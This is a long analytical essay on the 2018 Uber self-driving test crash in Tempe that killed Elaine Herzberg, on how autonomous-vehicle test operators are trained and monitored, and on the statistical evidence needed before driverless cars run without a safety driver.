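The bottom of the console was outside the cabin camera's view, so the footage doesn't show which phone was there. The streaming records prove that the show was playing, but they don't prove that the operator was watching it. Her account changed, which weakens her case, and in every version she was looking away from the road for five of the last six seconds before the crash.

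### Whether an attentive operator could have stopped

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The higher figure counts from when the radar detected her. The car was still leaving a bend then, and drivers in a bend don't usually look far outside their lane, so the lower figure counts from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road straightened and Herzberg was entering the lane next to the car's. The NTSB calculated that the operator had to brake fully within 3.5 seconds of the radar detection, or within 1.9 seconds of the road straightening.

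They seem to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time to impact. This is stricter than necessary, because a car that brakes steadily to a halt travels only half as far as it would in the same time without braking. At the deceleration the police had found possible there, the Volvo would have stopped from 44 mph in about 21 metres, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds at that speed. That gives the operator about 2.7 seconds from the end of the bend to start braking, or 4.3 from the radar detection.

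Marc Green, a human-factors specialist who has worked as an expert witness, thinks even the official estimate is far too generous. Among other things, he criticises a test in which a Tempe police officer drove the Volvo at 5 mph towards a colleague with a bicycle and saw her from 194 metres away, because the officer knew what to look for. Green also calculates that when the real car was 194 metres from the crash site, Herzberg had probably not yet stepped off the median.

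The police had shortened their result to 44 metres, or 2.2 seconds of driving, to allow for surprise and for differences between drivers. Green applies the same corrections to a starting distance of 107 metres and gets 1.25 seconds, or 0.98 seconds with a larger correction for surprise. He adds that a person approaching from the side stays at almost the same angle in a driver's view until the last half to three-quarters of a second, which makes them easy to miss.

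The criticism of the police test and the point about the angle are convincing, but the shortest times seem to come from a misreading. The NTSB used 107 metres because the car was that far from Herzberg when its radar detected her, and it found that nothing blocked the view from there. It never said that 107 metres was the greatest distance at which a person could see her in the dark, so it makes little sense to shorten that distance with corrections meant for visibility tests.

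Green's *Death By Uber 4* goes too far in concluding that most normal drivers would have hit Herzberg and that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome". Uber had trained Vasquez to look for people crossing away from crosswalks, and she told investigators that she routinely encountered them, so she had more reason than an ordinary driver to expect one. Even an operator who braked too late to stop could have slowed the car, and the short delay might have given Herzberg time to get out of its path.

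An attentive operator would therefore have had a good chance of preventing the death. That doesn't show how attentive a typical Uber operator would have been after an hour or dozens of laps. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and research on complacency suggests that such repetition makes people watch less carefully. Uber's safety plan depended on how its operators behaved, which the company had hardly measured.

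### One operator instead of two

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, each test car had a two-person crew. She began training as the second person, who tagged unusual events on a laptop while the driver watched the road.

In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one operator. It had installed a tablet that made tagging simpler, and with one person per car it could run more cars. The NTSB agreed that the tablet simplified the task but noted that the operator now had to look away from the road to use it. The change also removed a second person who might have spotted Herzberg or reminded Vasquez to watch the road.

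It also weakened Uber's supervision of its operators. The company encouraged them to report colleagues who broke the rules, but an operator working alone had no colleague to see her using her phone, and nobody ever reported Vasquez.

Uber could have checked the cabin video instead. Managers said they made random checks, but they couldn't document how often, and they admitted that most checks followed a report of a possible violation. Through these reviews, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. If her other shifts were like the last one, a few minutes of video would have revealed the problem. Uber gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

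Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, without any experience in safety management. The company's rules allowed up to ten hours of driving. It had no full policy on fatigue and followed its drug-testing policy only sporadically, although investigators found no sign that fatigue or drugs had affected Vasquez.

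Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, argued in a separate statement that Uber's managers had also become complacent, and that they decided they could do without the second person because testing seemed to be going so well. But Phoenix New Times, citing earlier reporting, says that one operations manager, Robbie Miller, emailed his superiors five days before the crash, shortly before he left, about frequent minor collisions and safety concerns that he said managers had ignored.

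Arizona did little to oversee self-driving tests. It did not require companies to apply if they tested with a person in the car. Its oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice, and state agencies told investigators that they had collected no information from the companies to monitor safety, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

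### The emergency brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person drove the car, but Uber had them switch off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

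After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with slightly different walking speeds and crossing angles. In 17 of them, the car avoided her without any action by the driver, because braking delayed it long enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. They also assumed that the system would identify her as a collision risk once she was fully within the sensors' view, 50 metres ahead. The simulated braking started 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. At that point, the real car was travelling at 43 to 44 mph. The NTSB gives 43 mph as the upper limit for the system's pedestrian function, so the car was at the edge of that function's range.

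Independent tests gave similar but less clear results. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. In a European safety test, a different Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided an adult pedestrian at speeds up to 37 mph. The factory system would therefore probably have made the crash much less severe, and may well have prevented it. The figure of 17 out of 20 doesn't mean Herzberg would have had an 85% chance of surviving, because Volvo chose the variations and didn't model sensor errors.

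The warning might have mattered as much as the brakes. In the simulations, it sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, about 1.5 seconds earlier than Vasquez looked up in the real crash.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. When it returned to public roads on 20 December 2018, it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

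| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators in the car | One | Two, with the passenger-seat operator doing the tagging |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of cabin video | A camera that sounds a chime after several seconds of looking away and notifies a supervisor |
| Time in the driver's seat | Up to ten hours, with a break after at most 4.5 | Up to four hours a shift, with a break after two |
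| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | Off during automated driving | On |
| Uber's emergency braking | Suppressed for one second, and not used just to soften an impact | Immediate, including to soften an impact |
| Change of classification | Software discards the tracking history | Software keeps the tracking history |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | No goal of crossing | Software considers that they may cross |
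| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber also set up an independent safety department and hired experienced people to run it. Uber had described the conflict with Volvo's system as a technical obstacle, but within nine months its engineers had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command should take priority. They could presumably have done this before the crash if Uber had considered it urgent enough.

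In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This shows that the engineers had fixed a known fault, but it is weaker evidence of how the software would handle hazards they hadn't met. Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms, though it had checked this only at speeds up to 25 mph.

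The NTSB said these changes began to address the problems. Uber expected to complete its new safety management system in about 2024, but it sold its self-driving division to Aurora in December 2020.

### The case against Vasquez

In March 2019, Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of nearby Yavapai County, decided that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death. In September 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide.

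In 2021, Vasquez's lawyers asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. They argued in an 83-page motion that the jurors should have heard about Uber's safety failures, including the removal of the second operator. They also said that an Uber employee had called a Tempe detective soon after the crash to warn about the company's practices and offer documents, which the detective never requested. According to the motion, a detective told the grand jury that he had never really considered how automation affects a backup driver. The lawyers also claimed that Uber had told operators that Volvo's emergency braking was always on. If so, Vasquez believed that the braking system would back her up. These are the defence's claims, and the police said that their investigation had been thorough and accurate.

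On 28 July 2023, before the case reached trial, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months without supervision. Newsday reports that the court can reduce the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completes her probation. She also had to pay restitution to the victims, including the insurance companies, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023).

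At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. That was true of the person in the driver's seat when Uber used two operators, but after the autumn of 2017 Uber gave that person a second task. Because of the plea, no jury had to decide which phone Vasquez was looking at, or whether an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg.

### The moral crumple zone

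The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a pattern she saw in accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame, even if that person had only limited control over what the system did, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it.

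The criminal case fits this description well. Uber designed the software to discard Herzberg's tracking history and to wait a second before braking. It also decided to switch off Volvo's automatic braking system and to have Vasquez work alone. Uber had far more time and expertise to make these decisions than Vasquez had to respond to them, yet prosecutors charged only her.

Green makes a similar argument about the NTSB, which named Vasquez's failure to monitor the car as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. He thinks investigators tend to choose whoever had the last chance to prevent an accident, and cites a review of 27 accidents, 26 of which investigators attributed to a human. He also finds the choice inconsistent, because Herzberg's decision to cross and the software's errors came just as close to the crash. This is a fair criticism of the label "probable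 cause", which most readers will take to mean blame.

The rest of the NTSB's work doesn't fit the pattern, though. It blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for poor oversight and a lack of protection against complacency. It made six recommendations to regulators, the state of Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle officials and Uber, and did not ask operators to try harder in any of them.

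Elish's argument also depends on the person having had little control, but Vasquez controlled what mattered most to her own part in the crash. She had a working brake pedal and a clear view of the road. She knew that Uber banned phone use while driving and could fire her for it. The show began streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that drive can't explain why she put it on, although months of uneventful driving might. If she was only listening to it and reading work messages, Uber is more responsible for distracting her, but she still chose to look down for seconds at a time.

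Green replies that nobody could watch the same road attentively for 73 laps. Probably nobody could stay perfectly attentive for that long, which would excuse a wandering mind or a slow reaction. It is a much weaker excuse for looking away for 26.5 seconds, which the NTSB called a clear example of deliberate distraction.

Vasquez shares the blame for the crash, but her misconduct doesn't make Uber less responsible. Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, even though it checked only occasionally, so it had good reason to expect that others were doing the same. If it had fired Vasquez a week before the crash, her replacement would have worked alone in the same car, with the same software and with automatic emergency braking still disabled, and probably nobody would have checked the video.

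## How operators are hired, trained, watched and laid off

Twenty months after the Tempe crash, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, published detailed guidance on choosing, training and supervising test operators (AVSC 2019). Uber helped to write it, along with Daimler, Ford, General Motors and Toyota. In December 2020, SAE International drew on it to revise its own road-testing guidance, J3018. Both documents are voluntary.

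### Selection and training

AVSC recommends hiring people who have held a driving licence for at least three years and committed no serious traffic offence in the last three. Applicants should also pass a driving test, a drug test and a criminal background check. AVSC advises interviewers to look for people who like new technology but are not "naively confident" in it. That attitude is sensible to look for, but AVSC gives no evidence that an interview can detect it.

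Trainees first learn to handle the car themselves, including in emergency manoeuvres on a closed course. They take a written and a practical test before they move on to the automated system, and two more tests before they supervise it on public roads. In the classroom they learn what each sensor does well and badly, so they know when to trust the car less. SAE International recommends that novices work alongside experienced testers.

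Before a trip, managers should brief the crew on software updates, the system's known limitations, the route and the weather. On the road, AVSC rules out personal phones, food and headphones, and limits conversation to the safe operation of the car. Afterwards, the crew should go over any unplanned takeovers with the engineers.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in his blog post *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), recommends that every company follow J3018 at a minimum. But he finds it "a bit light" on measuring whether operators reduce risk, because it seems to assume that trained operators will be effective. The same criticism applies to most of the countermeasures below.

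### What Waymo learned from its own employees

*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, a 2022 company report by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, gives an unusually detailed account of how Waymo thinks companies should manage tired operators. It describes 20 countermeasures and an early trial that helped persuade Waymo it needed them.

In 2012 and 2013, Google let employees who had not developed its driving system use it on freeways after two hours of training. They knew the company was monitoring them, but some used personal devices at length and some fell asleep for extended periods. By the end, all of them had clearly been inattentive at some point. Careless behaviour occurred in 66% of drives longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11% of drives shorter than 15 minutes.

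A longer drive leaves more time for a lapse, which accounts for some of that difference. But if lapses came at a steady rate and the short drives averaged ten minutes, the long ones would have had to average about an hour and a half to account for all of it. It seems more likely that people became less careful as the drive went on. These were office workers rather than trained operators, and Waymo has not published equivalent figures for its professional operators.

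The framework is mostly a set of recommendations, so it doesn't show what happens on a Waymo shift today. It also focuses on fatigue and drowsiness, which were probably not the problem in Tempe. Favaro and colleagues say some of the measures may also help with distraction, but that researchers still need to validate many of them for people who supervise automated cars.

### Two-person crews

AVSC recommends using two people during early testing so that the driver can concentrate on safety. Their work should be clearly divided, and either should be free to raise a concern. This means the company pays two people to test one car.

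Waymo found that a second person in the car was not enough to prevent fatigue. The colleague sits to one side, without a clear view of the driver's face, and may be busy or tired too. Operators told Waymo that they took pride in not looking tired and were reluctant to report a colleague they liked. Some timed their extra breaks to suit the other person. Drivers also paid less attention to their own fatigue because they assumed their colleague would speak up.

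Waymo has a financial interest in this conclusion, since using one operator per car saves money, but its reasons are plausible. It still recommends that new operators start in pairs and work alone only after further assessment, and only with certain software releases. No published comparison shows how many more software failures two people catch than one.

AVSC's advice to use pairs of operators early in testing is also somewhat at odds with the idea that supervision gets harder as the software improves. Favaro and colleagues raise a similar concern about the industry's view that operators of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training. They warn against applying that view to training on fatigue and complacency.

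### Attention cameras

A camera facing the operator can detect closed eyes, a drooping head or a long look away from the road. In Waymo's framework, the system responds with a tone, a flashing light or a vibration in the seat, and sends live video to several remote raters, who independently rate the operator's drowsiness on a five-level scale. Raters also check operators at intervals, without knowing whether the camera has flagged the person they are watching. A supervisor can then suggest a break or, in serious cases, send someone to collect the operator and the car.

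If raters check each operator every 20 minutes and each check takes one minute, a fleet of 100 cars keeps five raters fully occupied. The checks also burden operators, who have to work under continuous observation.

Cameras would probably have detected that Vasquez was looking down for long periods in Tempe. It is less clear how well they detect an operator who is facing the road but has stopped thinking about it, because they are poor at measuring whether someone understands the need to act. Favaro and colleagues cite research suggesting that this understanding matters more than having eyes on the threat or hands on the wheel.

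In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman wants cars to manage the operator's attention as well as measure it. If an operator doesn't respond to an alert, the car should drive more cautiously and eventually stop. He was writing mainly about privately owned cars, whose drivers have fooled monitoring cameras by wearing sunglasses or holding a phone above the steering wheel. A test company can at least discipline an employee who does this.

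The best public data on working operators come from automated shuttle buses in Linköping, Sweden. For *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (2025), Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues fitted all eight operators with eye-tracking glasses for the first and last hours of a shift. The researchers had decided in advance which directions an operator needed to check at each of six places on the route. Operators missed 58% of the necessary checks to the rear, 38% of those to the right and 21% of those to the left.

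The operators may have watched some of these directions with their peripheral vision, and the study did not compare them with people driving a bus by hand. The shuttles also travelled at only about 13 km/h. But these were experienced professional drivers who knew the glasses were recording them. They generally felt alert, so a company that checks only for tiredness would have missed the problem.

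### Breaks and shift limits

Breaks are meant to interrupt the decline in attention during a long watch, and limits on shift length are meant to prevent exhaustion. AVSC suggests at least 15 minutes off after every two hours of automated driving. It found no definitive research on how long an operator's shift should be, and points companies to American limits for other jobs, such as eight or nine hours of flying for pilots and ten hours of driving for bus drivers.

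In laboratory experiments, most of the decline in attention happened within about half an hour, so two hours is a long time to wait for a break. A 15-minute break after every two hours takes up 11% of the operator's time, while the same break after every half hour would take up a third. Shorter stints are therefore expensive, because American law generally counts breaks this short as paid work.

The Swedish results give some support for breaks. The operators rated themselves about one point sleepier on a nine-point scale over each hour of driving, but their ratings were not significantly higher in the last hour of the shift than in the first. Their blinks, which lengthen as people tire, were slightly longer in the last hour. The operators could take short breaks when they needed them, which may be why sleepiness did not build up over the day. The study covered only eight people for one shift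 each, so it can't show that breaks were the cause.

Limiting shift length doesn't ensure that operators get enough sleep at home. Ahlström and colleagues followed the operators for two months in 2023 and found that 27% of shifts came after less than six hours' sleep. Operators rated themselves as sleepy before or after only about 1% of shifts. They may have coped well with short nights or misjudged how sleepy they were. The researchers call their results a best case, because the employer had picked healthy, dedicated drivers and managed their hours carefully.

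Waymo surveys operators during the shift, asking them to rate their own sleepiness. An operator who answers six or more out of nine is meant to consider an extra break and fill in the survey again afterwards. When start times have to change, Waymo recommends moving them later rather than earlier, because people adjust their sleep more easily that way.

### Varied routes and small tasks

Varying the route should make supervision less repetitive than Vasquez's laps in Tempe, but neither AVSC nor Waymo cites an experiment that tested this on operators. Varied routes also make software changes harder to evaluate, because engineers learn more when they can run the old and new versions on the same streets. Operators may be worse at anticipating hazards on unfamiliar routes.

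Waymo also uses small tasks to break the monotony. If an operator has not interacted with the car for a while, the car may play a spoken question about driving conditions, which the operator answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. The timing varies so that experienced operators can't predict it. If the operator doesn't answer, the car may play another question, and a second miss can bring in support staff. Operators may ignore any question if they need to concentrate on the road.

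Favaro and colleagues cite studies in which such tasks improved driving and alertness, but only briefly. Other tasks made people worse supervisors in the flight-simulator experiments. Waymo's tasks may avoid this problem because they are much smaller, come only in quiet periods and concern the road itself. Testing this would require measuring whether operators who get the questions catch more software failures.

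A related measure deals with accidental takeovers. An operator might tap the accelerator when the car hits a pothole and switch off the automated driving without noticing. The car sounds an alert when control changes hands. If the operator then does nothing, Waymo's system can sound a second alert, but it can withhold it in an emergency, when it might distract the operator.

### Practice with faults

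AVSC recommends training operators with fault injection, in which trainers deliberately make the system fail and the trainee has to take over. Operators should repeat the exercise in refresher courses. Trainers should use a closed course or a simulator, and AVSC says they should never inject faults on public roads.

Practising takeovers on a test track should preserve the skill, since people forget what they don't practise. It does less to train operators to notice failures, because they expect them on a test track. Putting faults into ordinary shifts would test attention better, but it would endanger the public. Track practice also requires track time and trainers, and takes cars away from collecting data. AVSC reports no figures on how much the practice improves takeovers in traffic, or how soon the benefit fades.

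AVSC also wants training to get harder gradually. Trainees begin with scripted scenes in which they know what the car will do, then meet situations beyond its abilities, and finally ride along or act as co-driver on public roads. This protects novices from hazards they can't yet handle. But each step adds traffic and complexity, while a qualified operator's hardest task may be staying alert on a quiet road where the car has not failed for months, which no course can easily reproduce.

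### What the law requires

California allows companies to operate cars in automated mode on public roads only under its Vehicle Code and the DMV's rules in *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. For supervised testing, the code requires an employee or contractor in the driver's seat who monitors the car and can take over immediately. Before the 2026 revision, the DMV's rules also required a training programme that included defensive driving, and excluded people with a drink-driving conviction in the previous ten years. According to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, the DMV can revoke a permit if testing poses an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define.

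Britain relies more on ordinary traffic law. The operator, who may be inside or outside the car, needs the right driving licence and can face prosecution like any other driver. The Department for Transport's detailed advice on training and hours is not legally binding, nor is a separate guide to the job from BSI, the national standards body. Ignoring the advice could still count against a company in court after a crash.

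Germany's Road Traffic Act requires continuous monitoring of test vehicles. If the vehicle is designed to drive without a driver, a reliable "technical supervisor" must monitor it on site. Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl (2024), who studied automated shuttles in Germany, expect that such vehicles may need operators on board during a transitional period, for technical or legal reasons.

Many American states regulate only cars that their makers classify as Level 3 or above. Koopman calls this the "Level 2 loophole". Two companies could run almost identical cars with a person behind the wheel, and one could avoid the rules by calling its system Level 2. He wants states to regulate both. His argument is strong, because the public faces the same risk from either car and the operator needs the same skills.

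### The work as a job

Waymo's operators generally work for other companies, which Waymo calls transportation partners. Waymo develops the methods for managing fatigue, while the partner sets shifts and handles repeated problems. An operator who is often tired may get extra training or a new schedule, but may also lose permission to operate the cars. Neither AVSC nor Waymo's framework discusses what operators earn.

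Employers collect a great deal of information about operators. Besides the cameras, AVSC recommends random drug tests where the law allows, ongoing checks of driving records, and a duty to report medical conditions that could affect driving. Much of this is normal for professional drivers. It is unusual for several strangers to assess a driver's face live, though this may be hard to avoid if the job requires constant attention.

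Operators' own accounts are rare. For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 operators about how they coped with faulty software and learned what to expect of it. The researchers concluded that operators are forced to take on risks that built up earlier in the industry's development process, and that the job restricts their own development. Interviews with 26 people can't show how common these problems are, but the first conclusion fits what happened at Uber, where engineers left a known hazard for the operator to handle.

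The Linköping operators had a better arrangement, spending 60% of their working days on the shuttles and the rest driving a city bus or tram. This kept them in practice as drivers and meant they would still have a trade if the shuttles stopped running or no longer needed operators.

### Layoffs and new jobs

The best-documented layoffs followed failures. When Uber closed its Arizona programme in May 2018, it laid off about 300 people, most of them test operators, according to press reports at the time. That July it cut about 100 operators' jobs in Pittsburgh and San Francisco and created about 55 posts for "mission specialists", who would have more technical training and work on test tracks as well as roads. The former operators could apply for these posts.

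Operators can lose their jobs even when their employer has good procedures. In December 2021, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited how the developer Argo AI selected, trained and supervised its test drivers, according to AVSC. Argo closed less than a year later, when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it.

It is harder to find out what happens to operators when a programme succeeds. A company can move them to a new city or a new version of the software without announcing it, and contractors' layoffs may never appear in the developer's figures. Some related work remains. The outsourcing company TaskUs describes field staff who take manual control of cars, provide roadside support and help passengers. Others may become remote assistants, though one assistant may support several cars. AVSC (2026) published training guidance for remote assistants in August.

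### Reasons to stay quiet

Fear of being replaced seems a weak reason for operators to hide the software's faults. Their jobs end if the software succeeds, and hiding faults would make it look ready sooner. An operator who wanted to keep the job for longer would do better to report too many problems, though one person's reports are unlikely to change the schedule of a large programme. Operators can also lose their jobs when testing goes badly, as Uber's did.

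Pressure from managers could matter more. If a company uses a low number of takeovers to impress investors or regulators, its operators may learn that takeovers are unwelcome. They can't easily hide one, because the car records it, but they can describe a real failure as a precaution. They can also wait a little longer before braking, which is much worse. There is little evidence that this happens. A company can reduce the temptation by never rewarding operators for having few takeovers.

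The evidence that people hide their own tiredness is better, because Waymo's operators admitted it. Waymo recommends that employers keep operators' sleepiness ratings out of performance reviews and give tired operators useful work off the road. It also suggests anonymous surveys for people who don't want to speak to a supervisor. These are good ideas, but operators who could lose permission to drive after repeated fatigue still have a reason to hide it. The alternative work would help most if it paid the same as driving, which Favaro and colleagues don't discuss.

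AVSC wants companies to encourage operators to document safety concerns and share them openly. It doesn't describe how an operator could take a concern outside the company if managers ignored it, as Robbie Miller said managers at Uber had done. An operator who works for a contractor may have to raise concerns with an employer that depends on the developer for business.

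## The evidence needed before the operator leaves the car

Before a company removes the operator, it needs good reason to think the software is safe without one. The obvious evidence is the test fleet's record, but every car in that fleet had an operator in it.

### What a supervised record measures

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles with operators and has no crashes. The software may still have made ten mistakes that would each have caused a crash without an operator. If operators correct 99% of such mistakes, the chance that any of the ten gets through is only about one in ten. Without operators, the same cars would crash about ten times in the next million miles. A clean record is therefore as consistent with bad software and good operators as it is with good software. The rate of unmitigated failures is the software's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that operators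 miss, so it can be low because either factor is low.

Waymo's simulations of its early Phoenix driving suggest that without operators, its cars would have had 47 contacts with other road users instead of 18.

Crash rates in San Francisco also show how little a supervised record can predict about driverless cars. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover found that test cars with safety drivers crashed about as often as human drivers. Among driverless cars, those of Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, crashed more often than Waymo's. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the supervised average, though the comparison is rough because Waymo had driven only about a million driverless miles and Cruise about 750,000.

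### How many miles would be enough

Driving without an operator avoids this problem, and a short calculation gives the distance needed. Let r be the rate of some event, such as a death, per mile. If the rate is constant and the events are independent, the chance of driving n miles without one is

e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5% when

n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

A company that drives this far without an event can claim with 95% confidence that its cars' event rate is below r, because a car with a rate of r or more would have at most a 5% chance of driving that far without one.

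Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so the distance is 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are more common, so testing for them requires fewer miles.

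| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car is 20% better than people (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

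The 275 million miles in the top row is a best case because it assumes no deaths during testing. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. One or two deaths would not show that the car was worse than human drivers, who average three deaths in 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Google then had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million automated miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, about the distance in the RAND example, but it could drive those miles only after deciding to remove its operators. Waymo still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says this is because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference.

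### New software and old miles

The calculation also assumes that the death rate stays the same, but companies keep changing the software. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's driverless total grew by roughly 4 million miles a week, judging by the end-of-2025 figure in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). If each version stayed in use for six weeks, it would cover about 24 million miles. Even with no deaths in that distance, Waymo could claim only that the version's death rate was below 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than ten times the human rate.

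Adding up miles from different software versions is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the one before, since the older miles make the current one look worse than it is. But an update can introduce a fault. Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million, and a new version drives 20 million miles with twice that rate. The overall rate rises only to 0.72, so the fault would be easy to overlook.

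Waymo pools data from different versions of its software. It argues that recent miles count for more because the fleet has grown, and that splitting the data by version would make differences harder to detect. Both points are correct, but the pooled figure still covers several years of software, while a passenger rides with the latest version.

Engineers can check a single software version for a large change in the rate of a fairly common event, such as injury crashes. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a version would have about 16 in 24 million miles. If it had 32, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The same check would not work for deaths, which are too rare.

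### Disengagement reports

Companies can collect the data in California's disengagement reports while operators are still on board, which makes it an easy substitute for stronger evidence. People often use the reports to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement.

The companies may be counting different things. The state's old rules covered deactivations after a detected failure of the technology, and those where safety required the test driver to take control immediately. The rules it adopted in April 2026 cover only takeovers after a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. Under both, someone has to judge which takeovers qualify. Suppose two companies each have 100 takeovers in 100,000 miles. If one attributes ten of them to malfunctions and the other attributes 40, the first will report a disengagement every 10,000 miles and the second every 2,500,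 although their cars may be equally good.

Routes and operators differ too. A company can improve its figure by testing on quiet suburban roads, by keeping experimental software off public roads, or by hiring operators who wait longer before braking, which makes testing more dangerous.

Even if companies counted disengagements honestly and uniformly, the counts wouldn't give a crash rate. In Waymo's Phoenix simulations, fewer than one disengagement in 1,000 led to contact. If one in 50 did at another company, its cars could disengage a tenth as often as Waymo's and still be more dangerous. Disengagement counts are most useful for tracking one company's progress on the same routes, with the same definition and similarly cautious operators.

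Once the operator has left, there are no takeovers from the driver's seat to count, so regulators need other data. According to the law firm Covington (2026), companies must now report events such as collisions, failures that affect the driving task and cars becoming immobilised, depending on the permit and on whether the car needs a driver. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees an apparent traffic violation has also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the company must answer within 72 hours. These notices are better evidence than an operator's guess about what a car was going to do, because they concern what it did, but they cover only apparent violations that an officer sees.

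### Simulations, test tracks and minor crashes

Simulating what would have happened if the operator had not taken over is the most direct way to identify the crashes that operators prevented. This method has the weaknesses described earlier, especially its dependence on a model of how other people would have reacted. It also misses harmless mistakes that nobody in the car noticed.

Schwall and colleagues said that Waymo's 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two least severe classes of event. The more severe classes are much rarer and need many more miles, whether the crashes happen on the road or in simulation.

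On a closed course, engineers can repeat a dangerous situation without endangering anyone. The 3/r rule works here as well. If a car stops for a dummy pedestrian in all 300 tests, its failure rate in that test is below 1% with 95% confidence. But if the car met a similar pedestrian every 1,000 miles, a 1% failure rate would mean hitting someone every 100,000 miles. The tests also have to resemble real encounters. Passing 300 of them with a dummy in bright clothing is weak evidence that the car will stop for a person in dark clothing at night.

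Minor crashes are common enough to count, but they predict deaths only if the ratio between the two is stable. Americans have about 70 reported road injuries for every road death. Software may have a different ratio because it makes different mistakes. It might avoid nearly all parking scrapes and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry on a fast road. Waymo's injury crashes do seem to be less severe than those of human drivers. Its published figures imply that about 3 of 183 (1.6%) were serious or fatal, compared with about 6% in the human benchmark. Another company's software could have a higher share of serious crashes than human drivers do, and a low rate of minor crashes would then make it look safer than it is.

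### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can combine all the kinds of evidence above. The company starts with a main claim, for example that its cars can carry passengers in a particular city without an operator. It then divides this into smaller claims, one of which might be that the car can stop safely after losing a sensor, and gives evidence for each.

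Before a company removes the operator, it has to account for everything the operator did in its safety argument. If the operator noticed mud on a camera, the company has to show that the car can detect it. If the operator obeyed a police officer's hand signals, the software must understand them or reliably ask a remote assistant. An ordinary list of software tests might leave these jobs out.

Waymo says that before release it evaluates each new combination of hardware and software against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and the way the company operates it. The aim is an "absence of unreasonable risk". One comparison is with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching a conflict develop. This is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at their phones.

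Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in each driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software wouldn't repeat those drivers' mistakes. But crashes between human drivers don't include the kind that only software would cause, such as the Uber crash in which the software discarded a pedestrian's previous path each time it reclassified her.

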